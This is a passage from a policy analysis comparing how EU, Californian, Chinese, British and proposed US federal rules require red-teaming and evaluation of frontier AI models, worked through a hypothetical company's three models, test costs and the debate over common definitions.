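| Any market | None | None | None | The Seoul commitments, with internal and external red-teaming | Which of the models "match or exceed" the best |

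SB 53 applies to this company only because it trained Model B.

Model C could go on sale in all four places without anyone testing whether it helps people grow a pathogen or break into a network. The EU would require only documents, and China's tests would check the chatbot's answers for forbidden content.

### The shared plan

The simplest starting point is the Code of Practice, because it has the most detailed conditions on testers, access and records. If the company signs it, it can use one set of tests for most of the other rules.

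| Test | Models | Rules it can serve | What needs a different tester or record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question banks on content and refusals | A, B and C | China's standard | Questions in every language the service supports; a separate filing |
| Help with weapons and cyberattacks, and loss of control, with refusals trained away | A and B | AI Act, Code, Seoul; SB 53 for Model B | A full report for the AI Office; a public summary for California |
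| Harmful manipulation | A and B | Code | A report for the AI Office only |
| Attacks on the finished safeguards | A and B | AI Act, Code, Seoul; SB 53 for Model B | The same two records |
| Evaluation of the Code's four dangers by outsiders | A and B | Code, Seoul | Independent evaluators; California needs only a statement of how far they took part |
| Risks from the company's own use of the model | B | SB 53, and partly the Code | A confidential summary for California, normally every three months |
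| A short check for dangerous capabilities | C | No binding rule | An internal record, in case the Commission designates the model |

The Chinese tests should come first. They are quick to run, and a failure can mean retraining, which may make other results out of date. Otherwise, the company might pay specialists for a month's work on Model B and then have to retrain it because it refused too many questions about Chinese history. The company could instead retrain a separate version for China, but it would have to keep track of two models.

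Outside evaluation is the hardest part to share. The UK AI Security Institute might serve as an independent evaluator for cyberattacks, but the company can't make it take part or finish by the launch date, so the company should also look for private evaluators.

How much testing the company could lawfully skip depends on where it sells. If it sold only in Britain, it could release all three models untested. If it sold only in California, it could release Model A untested, but for Model B it would have to follow a framework it wrote itself, which would not have to include red-teaming or outside testers.

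If the company signed nothing, it would still have to do the Chinese assessment and the EU's adversarial testing of Models A and B to sell in all four places. Its own staff could do all of this, so it could drop the outside evaluators. It would no longer have to work through the Code's fixed list of dangers, but it would still have to assess systemic risks under the AI Act. If it left out manipulation, the AI Office could ask why.

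### The same company with $400 million in revenue

With revenue of $400 million, the company falls below SB 53's threshold, so the California duties in the first table no longer apply and the state requires only basic disclosures and incident reports. The company's duties outside California do not change.

The test plan would hardly change, because the EU still requires evaluations of Models A and B. Californians would lose most of the public account of those tests. But if the company sold Model B only in the United States, the lower revenue would exempt it from the only binding rule requiring it to assess the model for catastrophic risk.

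Fine notes in *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks* that the threshold applies to the previous calendar year's revenue. A company that earned $400 million in 2025 and $600 million in 2026 therefore becomes large on 1 January 2027. A company that earns $400 million but belongs to a much bigger group is already large, because its affiliates' revenue counts too.

### Attempts to agree on terms and tests

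NIST has its own definition of red-teaming, and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been drafting a document on the subject in their 42119 series on AI testing. That document could give the company and its evaluators a common vocabulary, but following it would not by itself prove compliance in Europe, because the AI Act presumes compliance only for providers that follow a European harmonised standard.

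Sharing results is harder than agreeing on terms. In a November 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, performance in several languages and its tendency to make things up when answering from a given text. They found that small differences in method could affect the results. The institutes' network later ran a joint exercise on AI agents, whose scores also depend on which tools they have and how many steps they may take.

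The company should therefore record the exact model version, prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing limits for every test in the plan. Without those details, the AI Office could not tell whether a score of 40% from a British test and one of 55% from the company's own staff reflected a change in the model or in the test.

SB 53's equivalence provision covers only incident reports. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that declares its intent to follow that document, and does follow it, meets the state's reporting duty. The provision does not let federal tests replace California's framework or transparency report.

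The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security was another attempt at common ground. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. The Next Web reported that signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and that the Call sets no common risk limits. A signatory could decide that outside testing of Model B was not appropriate and still keep its promise, so the Call adds nothing to the plan above.

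### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals in Congress for regulating frontier models, as they stood on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Covered models | Who tests or checks | Main condition on release |
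|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Foundation models above 10^26 operations, in the July text | Developers test; auditors and licensed verifiers check the bigger ones | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | "Advanced" models | Independent verification organisations | Government approval |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | "Frontier" models | Government evaluators working inside the company | Government safety standards |

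The first version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dated 22 July and since revised, shows how much a bill can change while keeping a familiar definition. It copies California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word, and it covers Model B but not Models A and C. Officials could raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it, so they could not add a small model that turned out to be dangerous.

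The July text of the bill defines catastrophic risk to include the clause in California's SB 53 on cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, but adds help with developing or releasing a "cyber weapon" that is not publicly available. Unlike California's clause, it would therefore cover a gang that uses Model B to write malicious code but launches the attack itself.

The bill also defines a large developer differently, as one that, over the previous 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A company with $600 million in annual revenue that spent $300 million a year on AI would be large in California but not under the bill, because its three-year spending would be $900 million. A company with $400 million in annual revenue that spent $400 million a year on AI would be large under the bill but not in California.

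Large developers would need an annual outside audit of whether they had followed their own frameworks. "Very large" developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether those frameworks were adequate. The verifier would report at least every six months. It would propose its own benchmarks and methods when it applied for a licence, so a company's choice of verifier would partly determine what counted as a proper test.

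The bill is more specific than California's SB 53 about new versions. It defines a substantial modification as a significant change to a model's deployment that calls for a new risk assessment, such as releasing the weights or adding a feature. The Commerce Department would write the detailed criteria, which SB 53 leaves to each company.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.

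The SAFE AI Act would change the test plan most. Government staff would test models before internal use and before release, so the company could not meet the requirement by hiring an evaluator of its choice. As Hashim and colleagues point out, most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law. The document does not define the frontier models the Act would cover, so Model A's developer can't tell from it whether the Act would apply.

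### Whether the definitions should be the same

Supporters of common definitions argue that the current ones put equally capable models under different rules. In *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado expects the legal definitions to diverge further. Maldonado wants Congress to have the Commerce Department's testing centre write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Such a definition could cover a distilled model that compute thresholds miss and exempt developers of harmless models from audits and reports.

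A single definition would also depend on measurements that experts have not agreed on. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises this objection to a proposed federal framework. It argues that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, or even cyber and CBRN capability, and that the framework would leave the testing centre to develop them later with the firms it evaluates. A single definition would not help much if two laboratories could apply it to Model B and reach opposite answers.

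The savings from avoiding duplicate tests are probably modest. At the prices used earlier, a benchmark, a run of automated attacks, two weeks of expert probing and a novice trial cost $112,420 in total. Repeating all four on Model B for a second regulator would cost less than 0.1 per cent of the model's training cost of about $135 million. Designing the tests, writing separate reports and waiting for approvals could cost far more, so common deadlines and report formats might save more money than a common definition of red-teaming.

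Opponents of a single text worry that it would set only the weakest requirements anyone would accept. The dispute became concrete in June 2026 with the draft Great American AI Act, from which the FRONTIER Act developed. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft also included a clause that would override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged that this clause would make it do more harm than good.

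In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute urged the Senate not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards. In the same letter, published by ARI (2026), the coalition also called for mandatory independent audits and for the government, not the companies, to set standards. A month later, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considered the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent than they are now.

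The history of the state laws gives this worry some support. New York dropped its clause on distilled models when it adopted California's definition. According to CSIS, California's legislators amended SB 53 in July 2025 to require a third-party evaluator, then removed the requirement before the final vote. The removal let large developers such as Model B's use only their own staff, though no developer is known to have cancelled an outside test because of it. CSIS describes the measures that the various texts share as the "minimum common denominator" acceptable to those involved.

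Legislators can share a definition without settling for the lightest duties attached to it. Illinois uses California's definition of a frontier model and still requires outside evaluation. The July FRONTIER text also started from California's wording but covered more cyberattacks.

There is also a good reason to keep some differences. China's question banks are meant to control what a public service tells its users, while SB 53 is meant to prevent disasters. A common list of dangers would make one government add tests it considers outside its role, or make another drop tests it wants. Maldonado favours a single definition of frontier models but would still leave discrimination to separate laws on how people use AI systems.

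Large Western developers appear to run one main testing programme and adapt the records to each market, judging by what they publish. OpenAI wrote a single Frontier Governance Framework for both SB 53 and the EU's Code, and its system cards report British and American government tests side by side. CSIS cites a 2025 comparison by Oxford researchers that found company frameworks closely aligned with the Code. Fine advises companies covered by both laws to build one programme that integrates them.

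This evidence is stronger on what companies promise than on how they test. The frameworks may also match the Code closely for reasons that have little to do with compliance. CSIS says the various texts are similar because the same companies and experts helped shape them.

Manipulation is the most likely exception among Western developers, since OpenAI may now test for it only because it signed the Code. The variation is clearer in China, where developers must test public chatbots for political content that no Western rule mentions.

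If companies do run one main testing programme, the strictest market's rules can improve testing elsewhere without a common law. When a company evaluates Model B for the AI Office, it also learns what the model might do in California. The benefit doesn't extend to models that no strict rule covers, such as Model C, or to results that the company doesn't have to publish.

A federal minimum standard like the one now before Congress would leave stronger state laws in place, but it would also give the company another set of duties. Regulators could reduce that burden by all accepting the same record of the version tested, the method and the tester, while keeping their own lists of dangers and limits on acceptable risk. SB 53 already allows something like this for incident reports, and California's legislature could extend the provision to evaluations.
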